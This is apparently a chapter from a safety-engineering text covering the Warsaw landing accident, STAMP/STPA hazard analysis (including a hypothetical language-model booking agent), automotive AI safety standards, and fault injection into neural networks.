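Earlier flights had reported wind shear, a sudden change of wind, and the crew added about 20 knots to their approach speed, as their airline's manual allowed. The aircraft also had a tailwind, and the crew banked slightly to the right against the crosswind. The right wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, but the left landing gear did not compress until nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. In between, the pilots tried the wheel brakes and moved the reverser levers to full, without effect. The spoilers and reversers then started to work, and the wheel brakes followed about four seconds later, once the wheels were turning fast enough. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres further on.

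The logic required the two legs together to carry 12,600 kg, about a fifth of the aircraft's 58.9-tonne weight, before the spoilers could extend. At that speed the wings still carried most of the weight, and extending the spoilers would have helped shift it onto the wheels.

A rough calculation suggests that the nine seconds mattered. The report gives an average deceleration of about 2.1 m/s² for the rollout. At that rate, stopping from the 87.5 m/s at which the right wheels touched down takes 87.5² / (2 × 2.1), or about 1,820 metres, and 2,030 metres of runway remained. By the time the left leg had compressed, the aircraft was slower but needed about 1,490 metres and had only 1,275. The margin in the first case is thin, though, since 10% less deceleration would have used it up.

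The investigators found that the aircraft was serviceable and that the crew had no means of overriding the lock-out in an emergency. The switches, computer, spoilers and reversers all did what their designers had specified. Warsaw is still not a pure case of an accident with nothing wrong in the parts, because the tread on three of the four main tyres was considerably worn, which could have helped the wheels slide on the water. The crew had also switched off the weather radar, paid no attention to a tailwind above the permitted limit, and tried to brake instead of taking off again.

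A fault injection campaign on the braking system might well have reproduced the problem without revealing it. If an experimenter forced the left leg's switch to report "not compressed" during a landing, the system would keep the reversers locked. Under a specification that treats locked reversers as the safe response to a missing landing signal, that would count as handling the fault correctly.

### Safety as a control problem

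Leveson's accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), describes accidents as failures of control instead of chains of breakages. A controller, which may be a program, a person or a whole company, issues commands, called control actions, to a process. It chooses them using a decision procedure and a process model, which is its information about the state of the process. Feedback from the process keeps this model up to date. Safety consists of constraints on the whole system, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor, and an accident happens when the control loops do not enforce them.

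At Warsaw, the braking logic was a controller. The key variable in its process model was whether the aircraft had landed, which it determined using feedback from the shock absorbers and the wheels. For nine seconds that variable was wrong, so the logic withheld the command that would have slowed the aircraft. The designers had enforced the constraint that spoilers and reversers must not deploy in flight, but in a way that violated another constraint, that an aircraft on the runway must be able to brake.

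The pilots were also controllers, and their process model, which Leveson calls a mental model when the controller is human, was wrong in the opposite direction. According to the investigators, the bounce of the right gear gave them the false impression that both legs were on the ground. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe a similar landing by a Tupolev in Moscow in 2012. After a soft touchdown in a crosswind, the switches did not register weight on the wheels, so the reversers did not deploy. The pilots, expecting reverse thrust, applied high engine power, which accelerated the aircraft forwards.

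STAMP also covers the people who design and manage a system. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) applies it to a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. After a short maintenance stop, operators were warming up the reactors with liquid ethylbenzene, which began to react with the catalyst pellets and produce gas. When the liquid in a separation vessel rose too high, an automatic system closed the exhaust to keep liquid out of the flare, the tower that burns off waste gas. Although the protective devices worked as designed, closing the exhaust also trapped the gas, and the reactor exploded.

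Everyone involved had believed that ethylbenzene would not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had changed over the years and nobody had repeated the tests. Similar incidents had occurred at other Shell plants without an explosion. In STAMP's terms, the designers and operators were using an outdated process model, and the feedback that should have corrected it did not reach them. Measures such as relief valve reliability would have given no warning.

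STAMP also covers component failures, since a broken sensor is one way for feedback to go wrong. This breadth lets analysts describe almost any accident as inadequate control, so no accident could count as evidence against the model. Its usefulness depends on whether analysts who use it find hazards that others miss.

### Unsafe control actions in a booking agent

Analysts apply STAMP before an accident through STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which has four steps in Leveson and Thomas's handbook:

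1. State the losses to prevent and the hazards, or states of the whole system, that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, with its controllers, commands and feedback.
3. Look for unsafe control actions: commands, or missing commands, that lead to a hazard in a particular context.
4. Write scenarios that explain how each unsafe control action could come about, and how a safe command could go unexecuted.

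An airline might let a language-model agent change bookings. The agent reads a passenger's messages, looks up flights, and sends commands to the reservation system. The airline wants to avoid two losses: a passenger misses a journey, or pays for one they did not want. The hazards might be that a booking differs from what the passenger agreed to (H1) and that a passenger who needs to travel has no seat (H2). "The model hallucinates" is not a hazard, because the handbook uses that term only for states of the whole system, and a hallucination is only a possible cause of a hazard.

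In the control structure, managers give the agent its instructions and permissions, the agent commands the reservation system, and the system replies to the agent. The managers also need feedback. If they see only the share of conversations that the agent closes without human help, they cannot tell a wrong change from a right one. Drawing the structure can expose such a gap before anyone examines individual commands.

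Analysts then go through each command and ask how it could be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways.

| How a command can be unsafe | Example from the booking agent | Hazard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The controller does not give it | The agent leaves the booking alone after the airline has cancelled the flight and the passenger has accepted a replacement | H2 |
| The controller gives it | The agent changes the booking when the passenger has only asked what a change would cost | H1 |
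| The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent cancels the old flight before securing a seat on the new one | H2 |
| The controller stops it too soon or continues it too long | The agent releases its hold on the new seat while the passenger is still paying | H2 |

The last row uses a seat hold because changing a flight is a single command with no duration. Changing a flight to the wrong date, or changing another passenger's booking, counts as giving a command that is unsafe in its context. The context must state what is true, such as "the passenger has only asked about the price", and not what the agent believes. A mistaken process model belongs in the scenarios, as a cause.

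Four scenarios could lead to the unwanted flight change for the passenger who asked about the price. The agent may treat "What would it cost to fly on Tuesday?" as a request to move the flight. The fare search may return "fare confirmed", which the agent takes for the passenger's consent. The managers may have instructed the agent to settle requests without unnecessary questions. Or the agent may request only a quotation, and the reservation system may change the flight anyway because its quotation function also makes bookings. A damaged memory chip could produce the same command, but all four scenarios can occur without one.

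Each unsafe control action gives rise to a constraint. Here, no change should reach the reservation system until the passenger has agreed to that flight at that price. Analysts can write this constraint without deciding who or what will enforce it or explaining why the agent misread the question. Leveson and Thomas do not let analysts discard an unsafe control action just because a safeguard already exists, such as a confirmation email that the passenger could answer. STPA is a worst-case method, and the email may land in a spam folder.

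### Software that does what its developers intended

Leveson argues in a 2026 paper that software "does not 'fail'" unless the underlying hardware does, which is rare today. Software neither wears out nor stops at random. It leads to losses when it does exactly what its developers intended and that behaviour is unsafe in the surrounding system. She traces most such losses to errors in the requirements. She divides these errors into wrong or incomplete assumptions about what the software or the controlled system should do, and unhandled states of the system or its surroundings.

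The loss of the Mars Polar Lander is an example of an accident without component failure. The lander's software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors on the legs registered a landing. The sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Some engineers expected this, but the software requirements did not mention it. The software engineers had chosen to start the program early to even out the load on the processor. According to Leveson and Thomas, the software responded to the false signals by shutting down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

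The software stopped the engines on a signal from the legs, as its developers intended, but they did not intend it to drop the spacecraft. By the definitions of Avižienis and colleagues, it failed because of a specification fault. Leveson's statement that software "does not fail" also leaves out programming slips, where the code differs from what the programmer meant to write. Such slips make the statement too sweeping, but they do not contradict her claim that most software losses come from requirements.

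A learned function departs further from her description, because its developers often did not intend its behaviour in either sense. In the English chemical plant, someone could find the instruction to leave all controls alone, see what it left out and rewrite it. If the booking agent treats questions about price as orders, there may be no such instruction to find. Nor can anyone look for missing cases by reading a neural network, because it computes an output for every input, including those unlike anything in its training data, whereas a program may lack an instruction for some state.

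Leveson's remark that software does not wear out also applies to a trained model, so a hardware reliability figure is as uninformative about the booking agent as it is about the lander. The first three steps of STPA also apply, because they do not require knowing how the controller reaches its decisions. Analysts already use them for pilots and plant operators, for whom no executable model exists, and in this respect a language-model agent is more like an operator than like the lander's software.

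The fourth step carries over less well to language models. In conventional software, the process model may sit in variables that an analyst can inspect, and investigators can ask a human operator what they believed. An analyst can read part of a language model's process model, namely the conversation and the replies from other software, but the rest depends on weights that nobody can read in the same way. If the agent chooses its words partly at random, the same conversation may also lead to different commands. Analysts can write "the agent misreads the question" as a scenario, but they may be unable to say which questions it would misread.

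*Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) applies STPA to the development and use of text-to-image models, along with failure mode and effects analysis, an older method for working out how each part or process step might fail. The study also covers data preparation and the combination of the image model with other models. Many of the problems it identifies lie in interactions between models, between the product and its users, or between development teams, which an inspection of the image model alone would not have covered. Both methods turned up some social and ethical harms, although neither was designed to look for them. The analysis was done on paper, so it shows that the methods can generate plausible hazards, but not that they predict which ones occur.

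### How good is the evidence for STPA?

Better evidence comes from chemical engineering. The industry's standard method is HAZOP (hazard and operability study), in which a team goes through a plant's design and asks what would happen if some quantity deviated from its intended value, for example if a pipe had no flow. In 2022, Jamal and colleagues published a comparison carried out at a fertiliser plant, which Leveson, in a 2026 paper, calls the most scientific and useful one available.

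The system under study removed carbon dioxide and had both automated and human controls. Before it went into operation, a HAZOP team of experts analysed it and recommended 436 actions, which independent reviewers checked for gaps. The plant later had a hydrogen fire. The HAZOP team had not identified that a valve supplying seal gas needed to shut when the methanator, one of the plant's reactors, tripped. An STPA team then analysed the same system without being told about the fire, using only information available before the plant started. It had less than half as many people as the HAZOP team and less than half the time, and it was less familiar with the plant. Both teams found physical problems such as blocked valves, but only the STPA team anticipated the causes of the incident and the corrections engineers made afterwards.

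That is a good result for STPA, but it comes from one plant and one incident. The way the case arose also favours STPA. The HAZOP team had already missed the cause when the comparison began, so on that item STPA could only match HAZOP or do better. A fair test would include plants where HAZOP had found the hazard that mattered. Leveson also does not report how many recommendations STPA produced, to compare with the 436, so we cannot tell whether STPA was more selective or just produced a different list.

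Leveson acknowledges that there are very few scientific comparisons of STPA with HAZOP and that many have weaknesses. For example, inexperienced teams often do the STPA part badly. This explains some of STPA's poor results, but it also means that the outcome depends on who does the analysis. The 2018 STPA Handbook makes the much stronger claim that STPA found every scenario the traditional methods did, and many more, in all the evaluations comparing them.

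Dependence on the analyst is awkward for Leveson because she had criticised chain-of-events models for it. Her example was a 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia, in which a pilot typed "R" into the navigation computer to select a beacon called Rozo and got one near Bogotá. She listed seven explanations of the step between the clearance and the wrong entry, from pilot error to the lack of an international standard, and argued that the choice among them might reflect the investigator more than the accident. Analysts using STPA are meant to look for all the explanations, which helps, but they still decide where the system ends and what counts as a loss. The handbook calls a system "an abstraction conceived by the analyst".

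The handbook calls the four ways in which a command can be unsafe "provably complete". This is plausible as a claim about the categories, since a controller either gives a command or does not, and a command that is right in itself can still come at the wrong time or last too long. However, an analyst who has all the categories can still miss contexts in which a command is unsafe. Thomas tried to make the search for contexts more systematic by describing each one as a combination of variable values, so that a computer can help generate the cases. For the booking agent, four yes-or-no variables might record whether the passenger has agreed, whether the airline has checked their identity, whether the new flight has a seat and whether the old flight still operates. An analyst can examine all 16 combinations for each command.

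The 16 rows are complete only for those four variables. Suppose a mother travels with a small child whose ticket is in a separate booking. She agrees to the new flight, the airline has checked her identity and the flight has a seat. Every entry in the row looks safe, but the agent's change separates her from the child. If nobody thought of linked bookings, no row includes them. One objection to a fault model is that it contains only what its makers thought of. The same objection applies to STPA, although starting from hazards instead of parts probably prompts people to think of more.

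STPA also produces no rate. Leveson's 2026 paper defines risk by how well the controls can enforce the safety constraints, but gives no unit for measuring this. An airline with forty unsafe control actions can rank them by the losses they lead to, as the handbook suggests, but cannot work out from STPA whether preventing one in a thousand wrong changes is worth the expense. Leveson and Thomas consider probabilities unsuitable here because software and people do not fail at random. As an example of a misleading rate, they cite a manufacturer's calculation that a cell in an aircraft's lithium-ion batteries would vent once in ten million flight hours. Two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. But one bad estimate does not make estimates useless, and anyone deciding how much to spend on a safeguard has to make one, if only implicitly.

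### Injecting an unsafe control action

A tester can turn the entries in an STPA table into injection experiments, and the handbook mentions test cases among the uses of its scenarios. To test the booking agent by error injection, the tester takes a conversation in which a passenger has only asked about a price and sends the reservation system a command to change the flight, as if the agent had issued it. The tester then checks whether the reservation system rejects the command, a member of staff notices it, or the passenger answers the confirmation email in time.

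The four categories provide part of a fault model. The fault might be a missing, unwanted or badly timed command, its location is the link between the agent and the reservation system, and the context determines when to inject it. The hazard also provides a criterion for judging the outcome. The tester compares the final booking with what the passenger agreed to, so does not have to assume that the undamaged agent's behaviour is correct.

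Suppose the tester injects 400 unwanted changes and the safeguards reverse 380 of them before the passenger loses anything. Coverage is 0.95, with a 95% interval of about ±0.02. This figure measures the safeguards, so it would stay much the same with a more competent agent. If the agent really makes unwanted changes in one conversation in 2,000, about one conversation in 40,000 ends with a change that nobody reverses. STPA doesn't estimate how often the agent makes unwanted changes or show that the injected cases resemble real ones. As with the two pedestrian recognisers, real coverage may be lower, because a conversation that confuses the agent may also make the passenger more likely to misunderstand the confirmation email.

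Such a test could still have been valuable at Warsaw. Before the accident, engineers could have simulated a fast landing on a wet runway and delayed the spoilers and reversers by nine seconds after touchdown, without knowing what might cause a delay. They would have seen the aircraft run off the end of the runway while the crew pulled levers that did nothing. This would have revealed the missing override to anyone who accepted that a delay was possible. But the engineers would have had to choose those landing conditions, because on a long, dry runway the aircraft would have stopped in time and the delay would have looked harmless.

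## Functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions in road-vehicle standards

Makers of automated cars, like the engineers in the imagined Warsaw test, must find the conditions in which their system is dangerous. An international standard published in 2022 is largely about how to do this. It complements an older standard that covers malfunctions, and a later specification extends both to AI.

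### Three documents for one car

ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard that Salay and colleagues examined, covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a car's electronics. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) quotes the standard's definition of malfunctioning behaviour, which includes any unintended behaviour "with respect to its design intent". A flipped bit in the brake controller or a programming mistake can cause such behaviour. The standard assumes that the design itself is safe.

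ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. According to its introduction, a system that senses its surroundings can behave dangerously without any of the faults that ISO 26262 addresses, and this is particularly relevant to machine learning (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022). The standard excludes cybersecurity threats, which have their own standard, and established functions such as airbags.

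The third document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), appeared in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which is more provisional than a full standard. It lists output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors as three sources of risk in a car's AI elements. An output insufficiency is an inadequate output from a part of the system in which nothing has broken. The August 2024 draft adapts clauses of ISO 26262 to handle malfunctions and extends ISO 21448 to handle insufficiencies. For the car with automatic braking, a flipped bit in the chip that runs the neural network counts as a malfunction, while a training set with too few crouching people counts as an insufficiency. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), ISO 26262 still applies to the car as a whole and to its other parts, including AI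 components that are not models. ISO already lists ISO/PAS 8800 for revision.

Outside the car industry, the general guidance is ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It sorts AI technologies into classes, partly by how well existing standards can demonstrate their safety. ISO considers ISO 26262 sufficient for some AI in cars, and this case corresponds to Class I. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts parts of the technical report's framework without using its classes explicitly.

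Fu, Seemann and colleagues (2024), in *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems*, classified more than 2,500 disengagements, in which automated driving ended during road tests, from California's 2021 reports. Functional insufficiencies caused five times as many as faults did. If those were the only two causes, preventing every fault would have prevented one disengagement in six. But the companies running the tests wrote the reports themselves, often ambiguously and with different amounts of detail. The ratio may also be different for crashes than for disengagements.

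### Insufficiencies, triggers and a circular definition

ISO distinguishes two kinds of functional insufficiency. An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour when a triggering condition activates it. For example, the specification for a cruise control might allow too short a distance to the car in front. A performance insufficiency is a technical limitation with the same effect, such as a sensor with too short a range. Both terms also cover a system's inability to prevent or detect foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep while supervising the car.

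A triggering condition is a specific condition in a scenario that starts the reaction leading to hazardous behaviour. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes on a motorway. The triggering condition is the circumstance that led to the mistake, perhaps an unusual angle of the sign, and the performance insufficiency is the system's poor recognition. ISO calls a limitation or circumstance only "potential" until someone has shown that it can contribute to hazardous behaviour.

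Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, found that these definitions are circular. ISO 21448 defines a hazard, a triggering condition and both kinds of insufficiency by reference to hazardous behaviour, a term that neither it nor ISO 26262 defines. The diagrams in ISO 21448 show hazardous behaviour as the result of a triggering condition activating an insufficiency, so they explain it using terms that themselves depend on it. This leaves the standard's central goal, SOTIF, without a clear definition. This matters in practice because a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping requires safety assessors to be competent in ISO 21448.

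Putze and colleagues propose starting from harm, which ISO 26262 defines as physical injury or damage to people's health. A hazard would then be a potential source of harm, and hazardous behaviour would be behaviour that can lead to a hazard. The other definitions could stay largely as they are. Since these two changes remove the circularity, it looks like a drafting mistake and not a flaw in the underlying idea. The changes would not fix another problem, which is that ISO defines the intended functionality as the specified functionality. Putze and colleagues point out that what engineers specify, what they intend and what society demands can all differ.

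### An animal missing from the training data

UL Solutions' *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence Are Addressed in ISO/PAS* (2025), an article by a safety-testing company, gives the example of a training set with no animals. With a wild boar, the chain of events might be as follows.

1. The makers list what the network must recognise: vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and road signs. Nobody thinks of animals, so nobody collects photographs of them. This is an insufficiency of specification, and every car of that model has it.
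2. A boar walks onto a country road ahead of one of the cars. Its presence is the triggering condition.
3. The network reports nothing, or reports the boar as something harmless. This is the output insufficiency.
4. The car does not slow down, which is the hazardous behaviour.
5. The boar stays in the lane, the driver does not react, and the car hits it. The driver may be injured.

Even if the specification had included animals, the network could still have missed one at dusk if the makers had collected only daytime photographs. They could classify that miss as a performance insufficiency of the network. They could also trace it to a gap in their data requirements and classify it as an insufficiency of specification, because ISO includes gaps in such derived requirements in that category. The classification therefore depends partly on how far back the makers look for the cause.

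Step 3 is a simplification, because the network processes many images a second. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, point out that one missed detection may be harmless, while repeated misses on the way to an obstacle may cause a collision. A car travelling at 20 metres a second and braking at 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop. If the boar becomes visible at 80 metres, the car has 40 metres, or two seconds, before it must start braking. At 20 images a second, the network processes about 40 images in that time. A network that missed one image in twenty at random would almost never miss the boar in all 40, but a network trained without any images of animals might.

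This affects how engineers should write requirements. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for the British standards body BSI, works through the example of a road-sign detector. One requirement is that the detector correctly detects stop signs in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. If this is an average over all frames, a detector could meet it by missing an occasional frame of every sign, which would be fairly safe, or by missing one sign in twenty completely, in which case a car relying on it would drive through stop signs. The per-frame figure alone does not rule out the second detector, although the limit Hawkins starts from, a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, could. Czarnecki and Kuwajima would instead limit the pattern of errors, for example the total time during an approach in which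 the detector misses the obstacle.

### Comparison with fault, error and failure

The chain resembles the one for the stuck memory cell in the brake controller.

| Stage | Stuck memory cell | Boar on the road |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cause | Fault: one cell in one car sticks at 1 | Functional insufficiency: the specification for every car omits animals |
| Activation | The program uses the cell | Triggering condition: a boar walks onto the road |
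| Wrong value | Error: a wheel speed of 2 km/h reads as 130 | Output insufficiency: the network reports no obstacle |
| Outcome | Failure: the pressure command is wrong | Hazardous behaviour: the car keeps its speed |

ISO accepts that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults. It treats them separately because they require different measures.

The main difference is that the memory cell sticks at an unpredictable time and the program then uses it during ordinary work, whereas the gap in the specification exists from the start and the boar arrives at an unpredictable time. An engineer can therefore assign a rate to the triggering condition, the boar's arrival, but not to the insufficiency in the specification.

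Errors are also harder to identify. Czarnecki and Kuwajima quote ISO 26262's definition of an error as a discrepancy between a computed value and the "true, specified or theoretically correct value". For the boar and the crouching pedestrian, only a person's label can supply that value. Czarnecki and Kuwajima argue that no single correct answer exists for software that predicts what other road users will do, because a pedestrian at the kerb may cross or wait. They suggest judging such software by whether it allows for the likely possibilities. Fu and colleagues show a car that detected and tracked a pedestrian correctly but failed to predict that the pedestrian would cross, so the driver had to take over.

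The last stage is judged by a different standard. A failure is a departure from correct service, whereas hazardous behaviour is judged by the harm it can do. The car that keeps its speed may therefore be hazardous while following its specification exactly.

### Scenarios instead of faults

In Arlat and colleagues' terms, the boar is an activation, not a fault. ISO nevertheless lists the "injection of potential triggering conditions" among its test methods. The tester can put a boar on a simulated road, or a dummy boar on a test track, and watch the car. A set of scenarios replaces the fault set, and each scenario is a sequence of scenes connected by actions and events.

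For known triggering conditions, the calculation is similar to the one for bit flips. Putze and colleagues put an upper limit on the probability of a harm by adding up, over every known combination of triggering condition T, hazardous behaviour B and hazardous event E,

P(T) × P(B | T) × P(E | B, T) × P(harm | E, B, T).

A hazardous event is a hazard in circumstances where it can cause harm, in this case a car driving towards a boar in its lane without slowing down. In an example with invented numbers, a boar appears ahead of the car 10⁻⁴ times an hour. The car fails to slow down in 90% of cases, the boar is in its lane in half of those, and 2% of those events injure someone. The injury rate is therefore 10⁻⁴ × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 9 × 10⁻⁷ an hour. If retraining with photographs of boars cut the 90% to 1%, the rate would fall to 10⁻⁸. The first two factors correspond to λ, the rate of effective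 faults, and 1 − c, the unhandled share, in the formula for the brake controller.

The calculation assumes the harm arises only through combinations the makers have identified. If nobody thought of boars, the sum leaves them out, and the result can look excellent even for a car that would hit every boar it encountered. ISO 21448 therefore separates evaluating known hazardous scenarios from searching for unknown ones.

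One way to limit the risk from unknown scenarios is to drive a long way and count. If hazardous behaviour occurs at a constant average rate R, the probability of seeing none in τ hours is e^(−Rτ). To claim with confidence α that the rate is no higher than R, the makers must therefore drive

τ = −ln(1 − α) / R

hours without an event. An example in an annex to ISO 21448, which Putze and colleagues analyse, uses this formula after working out the permissible R from the permissible rate of harm. If the makers accept one serious injury in 10⁸ hours, and one hazardous behaviour in 1,000 leads to such an injury, then R is 10⁻⁵ an hour. At 95% confidence, τ is about 300,000 hours, which a hundred cars driving ten hours a day would complete in 300 days.

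Putze and colleagues object that this example doesn't account for several hazardous behaviours leading to the same harm. If two such behaviours each used the whole allowance, the total risk would be twice the limit. They also object to treating the share of behaviours that lead to injury as a fixed number known from field data, because that share depends on the car. For example, a car that takes motorways where it can will follow more lorries and so be under falling ice more often.

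Koopman and Widen doubt that makers can find enough hazardous scenarios before release. They worry that hazards follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a very large number of hazards are each very rare. For example, 10,000 situations that each occur once in a billion hours would together produce an event every 100,000 hours. A fleet driving 300,000 hours would encounter about three of them. If the makers retrained the network to handle those three, 9,997 would remain, and the total rate would fall by only 0.03%.

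ISO 21448 requires makers to monitor cars after release, and according to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800 recommends deriving new safety requirements from insufficiencies found in operation. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that ISO 21448 is iterative but object that it still presumes an acceptable level of risk at first release. They prefer the approach of UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, which recognises that considerable uncertainty may remain at release and requires makers to track safety indicators. This approach acknowledges the risk from rare hazards more openly, but people on public roads are still the first to encounter them.

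The standards give less help with finding gaps in a specification. *Risk Management Core* (2023) criticises ISO 21448 for describing how to identify performance insufficiencies but not referring to any method for identifying insufficiencies of specification, such as the missing boar. The standard's bibliography does cite the STPA handbook, and the draft of ISO/PAS 8800 includes a worked STPA example, so makers have at least one method for finding triggering conditions. ISO/PAS 8800 also assumes that someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole car into performance targets for the AI component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that this has not been done for cars that drive themselves and ask a person to take over when necessary.

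### Harm that the car does not cause by crashing

Koopman and Widen also argue that the standards treat safety too narrowly, because they focus on injuries from a vehicle's own dangerous behaviour. By 2023, the San Francisco fire department had reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work. Many such problems occur when a car stops because it cannot handle a situation safely. Nobody showed that any of these incidents harmed anyone, but a stopped car can delay an ambulance.

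Fault-injection testers often count a safe stop as a success. If a bit flip in the planning computer makes a robotaxi stop in its lane, they may record the fault as correctly handled, but whether the stop was safe depends on what was behind the car.

Koopman and Widen propose defining safety as meeting a set of constraints that includes legal and ethical ones as well as a limit on overall risk. The existing definitions arguably allow for this already, since a blocked ambulance could lead to physical injury, but Koopman and Widen reject such reinterpretation because companies that want to comply cheaply will choose the narrowest reading. However, their own definitions include patterns of harm across a city and requirements that courts have not yet established, which few testers could check before release.

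### Can an input be a fault?

Some engineers define faults broadly enough to include inputs. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by specialists from aviation, rail and the car industry, takes its definition of a fault from Laprie, a co-author of the 2004 taxonomy. That definition does not require the cause to be inside the system. If an attacker puts a sticker on a stop sign and the network misreads it, the sticker fits the definition, as do fog and the boar.

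The objection to calling such an input a fault is that a car has to deal with whatever appears on the roads it was sold for. If every valid input that the network gets wrong were a fault, a network that missed half of all pedestrians could count as sound, and the pedestrians as faulty inputs. ISO avoids this by calling the boar a triggering condition and placing the insufficiency in the car. Fu and colleagues take the same view of the pedestrian whose crossing the software failed to predict, and state that neither the car nor its driving system had a fault as ISO 26262 defines it.

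Both positions involve an outside event and an internal weakness, and they differ over which one to call the fault. Avižienis and colleagues count attacks as external faults, but they hold that an external fault can cause an error only if the system already has an internal weakness, which they call a vulnerability. The sticker causes an error only if the network can be fooled by it, just as the boar causes one only if the network has never learned about animals. For an attack, it is natural to call the outside event the fault because somebody intended the harm.

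A rule that valid inputs are never faults also has to define which inputs are valid. For this, the car industry uses the operational design domain, the specific conditions in which a system is designed to work. Makers could exclude roads where animals may appear, and the boar would then be outside the domain although neither it nor the network had changed. That would make the car safer only if something kept the car off those roads. Koopman and Widen stress that a car without a human driver has to enforce such limits itself, and that a learned component may not recognise when a situation is unfamiliar. In their example, the car is on a road where it is allowed to drive, but its network fails to recognise a construction worker in yellow because the training data contained too few people in yellow clothing.

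Hawkins describes a filter that rejects images that are too dark or noisy, or that come from a camera with dead pixels, so that the car can enter a safe state. The safeguard is partial, since a clear daytime photograph of a boar would pass the filter. Dead pixels are a fault in the camera, but the network receives the spoiled image as input, so here too, whether the problem counts as a fault depends on where one draws the system's boundary.

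The choice of label determines what a tester should compare. A sticker should not change the car's behaviour, so the tester can compare runs with and without it. A boar should change the car's behaviour, but the tester can know this only from a requirement that cars brake for animals, which the makers' specification lacks.

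## Hardware faults in learned models

A flipped bit in the chip running a neural network is clearly a fault, whereas engineers may disagree about whether a boar on the road is one. The chip holds the wrong value, and a tester can run the same images on an undamaged chip to measure how much of the model's bad behaviour the fault accounts for. Fault injection therefore works on a learned system's memory and arithmetic much as it worked on the Delta-4 network controllers.

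### What a flipped bit does to a weight

Many neural networks store each weight in 16 bits. In the format called float16, one bit holds the sign, five hold an exponent e and ten hold a fraction m. For ordinary positive weights, the value is

2^(e − 15) × (1 + m / 1024).

A weight of 0.5 has m = 0 and e = 14, which is 01110 in binary. If the lowest bit of the fraction flips, m becomes 1 and the weight becomes about 0.5005. If the top bit of the exponent flips, 01110 becomes 11110, e goes from 14 to 30, and the weight becomes 2^15, or 32,768.

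An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the products. Suppose the input for this weight is 0.2 and the other products add up to 3, so the correct sum is 3.1. With the flipped fraction bit, the sum is 3.1001. With the flipped exponent bit, it is about 6,557, and the next layer receives a number about 2,000 times too large. Flipping the exponent's second-highest bit from 1 to 0 instead shrinks the weight to about 0.002 and the sum to 3.0004, which usually matters little in a network with billions of weights.

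Consistent with this arithmetic, Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, injected faults into three language models on thirteen tasks and found that particular exponent bits caused most of the damage in float16. A language model processes the whole prompt, then produces its answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time. Faults that occurred while the model was processing the prompt or producing the first token did more harm than later ones, because every later token builds on those results.

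### TensorFI, BinFI and DriveFI

The earlier tools mostly corrupted the results of calculations and left the weights unchanged. TensorFI works on programs written in Google's TensorFlow framework, which represents a model as a graph of operations. It makes a copy of the graph in which each operation can corrupt its own output, for example by setting it to zero or flipping one bit. Chen, Narayanan and colleagues (2020) assume in *TensorFI* that the model's weights and inputs are correct, because otherwise they could not judge a damaged run by comparing it with an undamaged one.

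BinFI, an extension of TensorFI, searches for critical bits, which change the model's answer when flipped. Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) noticed that in most of the functions in a neural network, a larger input error produces a larger output error. So if flipping one bit of a number changes the answer, flipping a higher bit in the same direction should change it too, and a tester can find the boundary between critical and non-critical bits by repeatedly halving the range. BinFI found 99.56% of the critical bits with about a fifth of the computation needed to flip every bit.

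In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) used DriveFI to test two complete driving systems, one from Nvidia and one from Baidu. They counted a fault as hazardous if the car's stopping distance became longer than the distance it could travel without hitting anything, whether or not the fault changed the network's answer.

Over several weeks, 5,000 random injections produced no hazards. The driving systems recalculated their commands 60 to 100 times a second, so a brief error rarely lasted long enough to reach the wheels, and other software smoothed out sudden changes. The group then built a statistical model of how errors spread through the system and used it to select 561 faults from 98,400 candidates. The selection took less than four hours, whereas testing every candidate would have taken 615 days. When the group injected the selected faults,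 460 caused hazards, all in 68 of the 7,200 driving scenes.

In one of these scenes, the car was accelerating on a motorway when another car moved into its lane, reducing the safety margin from 20 metres to 2. An injected fault then raised the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, and the cars collided. The same fault a few seconds earlier might have been harmless. The other car acted like a triggering condition, although the throttle fault itself was ordinary.

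Danger was concentrated in a few scenes, which helps explain why the random injections found nothing. Only 1.93% of the random single-bit flips, or roughly 97 in 5,000, changed the commands to the car's controls. If those 97 had been spread evenly over the 7,200 scenes, about 0.9 of them (97 × 68 / 7,200) would be expected to fall in the 68 dangerous ones. A campaign of that size could easily record perfect coverage even if some faults would crash the car.

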